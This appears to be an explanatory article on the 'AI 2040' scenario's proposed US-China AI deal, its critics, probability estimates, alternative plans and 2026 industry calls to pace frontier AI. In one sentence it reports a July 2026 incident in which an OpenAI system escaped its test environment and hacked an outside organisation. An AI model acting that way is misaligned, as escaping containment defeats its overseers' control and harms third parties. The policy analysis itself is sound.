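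*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that the plan describes in detail how governments would watch each other but hardly mentions how they would decide what to ban. In one 2031 episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators disagree. The President calls Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

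The critique compares this to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's procedures do for trade disputes. Here, each government would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy. Before anyone used that power, each would want to know what had happened, and the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disagreement among experts rather than a clear signal like a nuclear launch on radar.

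Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include. He welcomed proposals for a better system and argued that even a loose arrangement with open research would be a large improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of rules would stop governments from signing, which seems right. In the scenario, countries decide according to their bargaining power. In 2029 America would often get its way, and Beijing would know that before signing. Between equals, the same arrangement could lead to deadlock, so a late deal would need agreed procedures even more than an early one.

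AI 2040 proposes a plan that its authors do not expect governments to adopt. Friedman reports that their individual estimates of the chance of adoption range from 3% to 15%, and Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and hacked an outside organisation. Combined with the 48% chance that a deal fails within ten years, his 18% implies about a 9% chance that governments will sign one and keep it intact for a decade.

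### The other plans

The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives, which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, summarises briefly. China's position affects them differently:

| Plan | What the United States does | If China is near parity |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly and openly | An even split is easier to accept |
| B | Slows China by pressure or sabotage, and slows down somewhat itself | China can resist and retaliate more effectively |
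| C | Uses its lead for a short safety slowdown | There is little or no lead to use |
| D | Races to superintelligence | The United States is less likely to win |
| S | Stops development, together with other countries | Both give up about the same amount |

Plan B ranges from strict export controls to cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects and military strikes. It gains time without Chinese consent, but it could start the war that a deal is meant to prevent. Plan C allows a delay of only a few months, since Kokotajlo puts the American lead at about six months. Plan D is roughly the present course. After the July incident, Kokotajlo lowered its probability from 30% to 20%.

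Plan S has several versions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty with an international body to monitor AI, ban large training runs and restrict research. Countries that broke it could face sanctions or the destruction of their data centres. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader suggested also dismantling the chip industry's most advanced factories and machines, and estimated that rebuilding them and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A. His main worry was that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could matter a great deal in a world with almost no data centres, though it would matter little in a world full of them.

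If China reaches parity before AGI arrives, Plan C becomes nearly useless and Plan B more dangerous. The United States would then have to choose between racing an equal and making a deal. But Mowshowitz concedes that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because it would have drawbacks and little benefit. Many officials would also oppose it if AGI had not arrived by 2032, so support for a deal could be weakest just before one was needed.

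### The 2026 calls to slow down

Some people who build AI have asked for slower development without endorsing anything as far-reaching as Plan A. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter called for governments to be able to slow AI down and to coordinate with each other, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Such an effort would achieve little without China, which has the only companies near the frontier outside the US.

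Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Washington could impose all these rules on American companies without China's agreement, which makes them easier to adopt than Plan A.

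The American lead limits how often American companies could wait without China's cooperation. Three waits of 60 to 90 days would total six to nine months, and the AI Futures Project put the lead at about seven months in August. If Chinese companies kept working at full speed, three waits could use up most or all of it. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies relied on copying American models, because they would have less to copy during each wait. But if AGI came in the 2030s and China had caught up by then, even one wait could put American companies behind, unless Chinese companies waited too.
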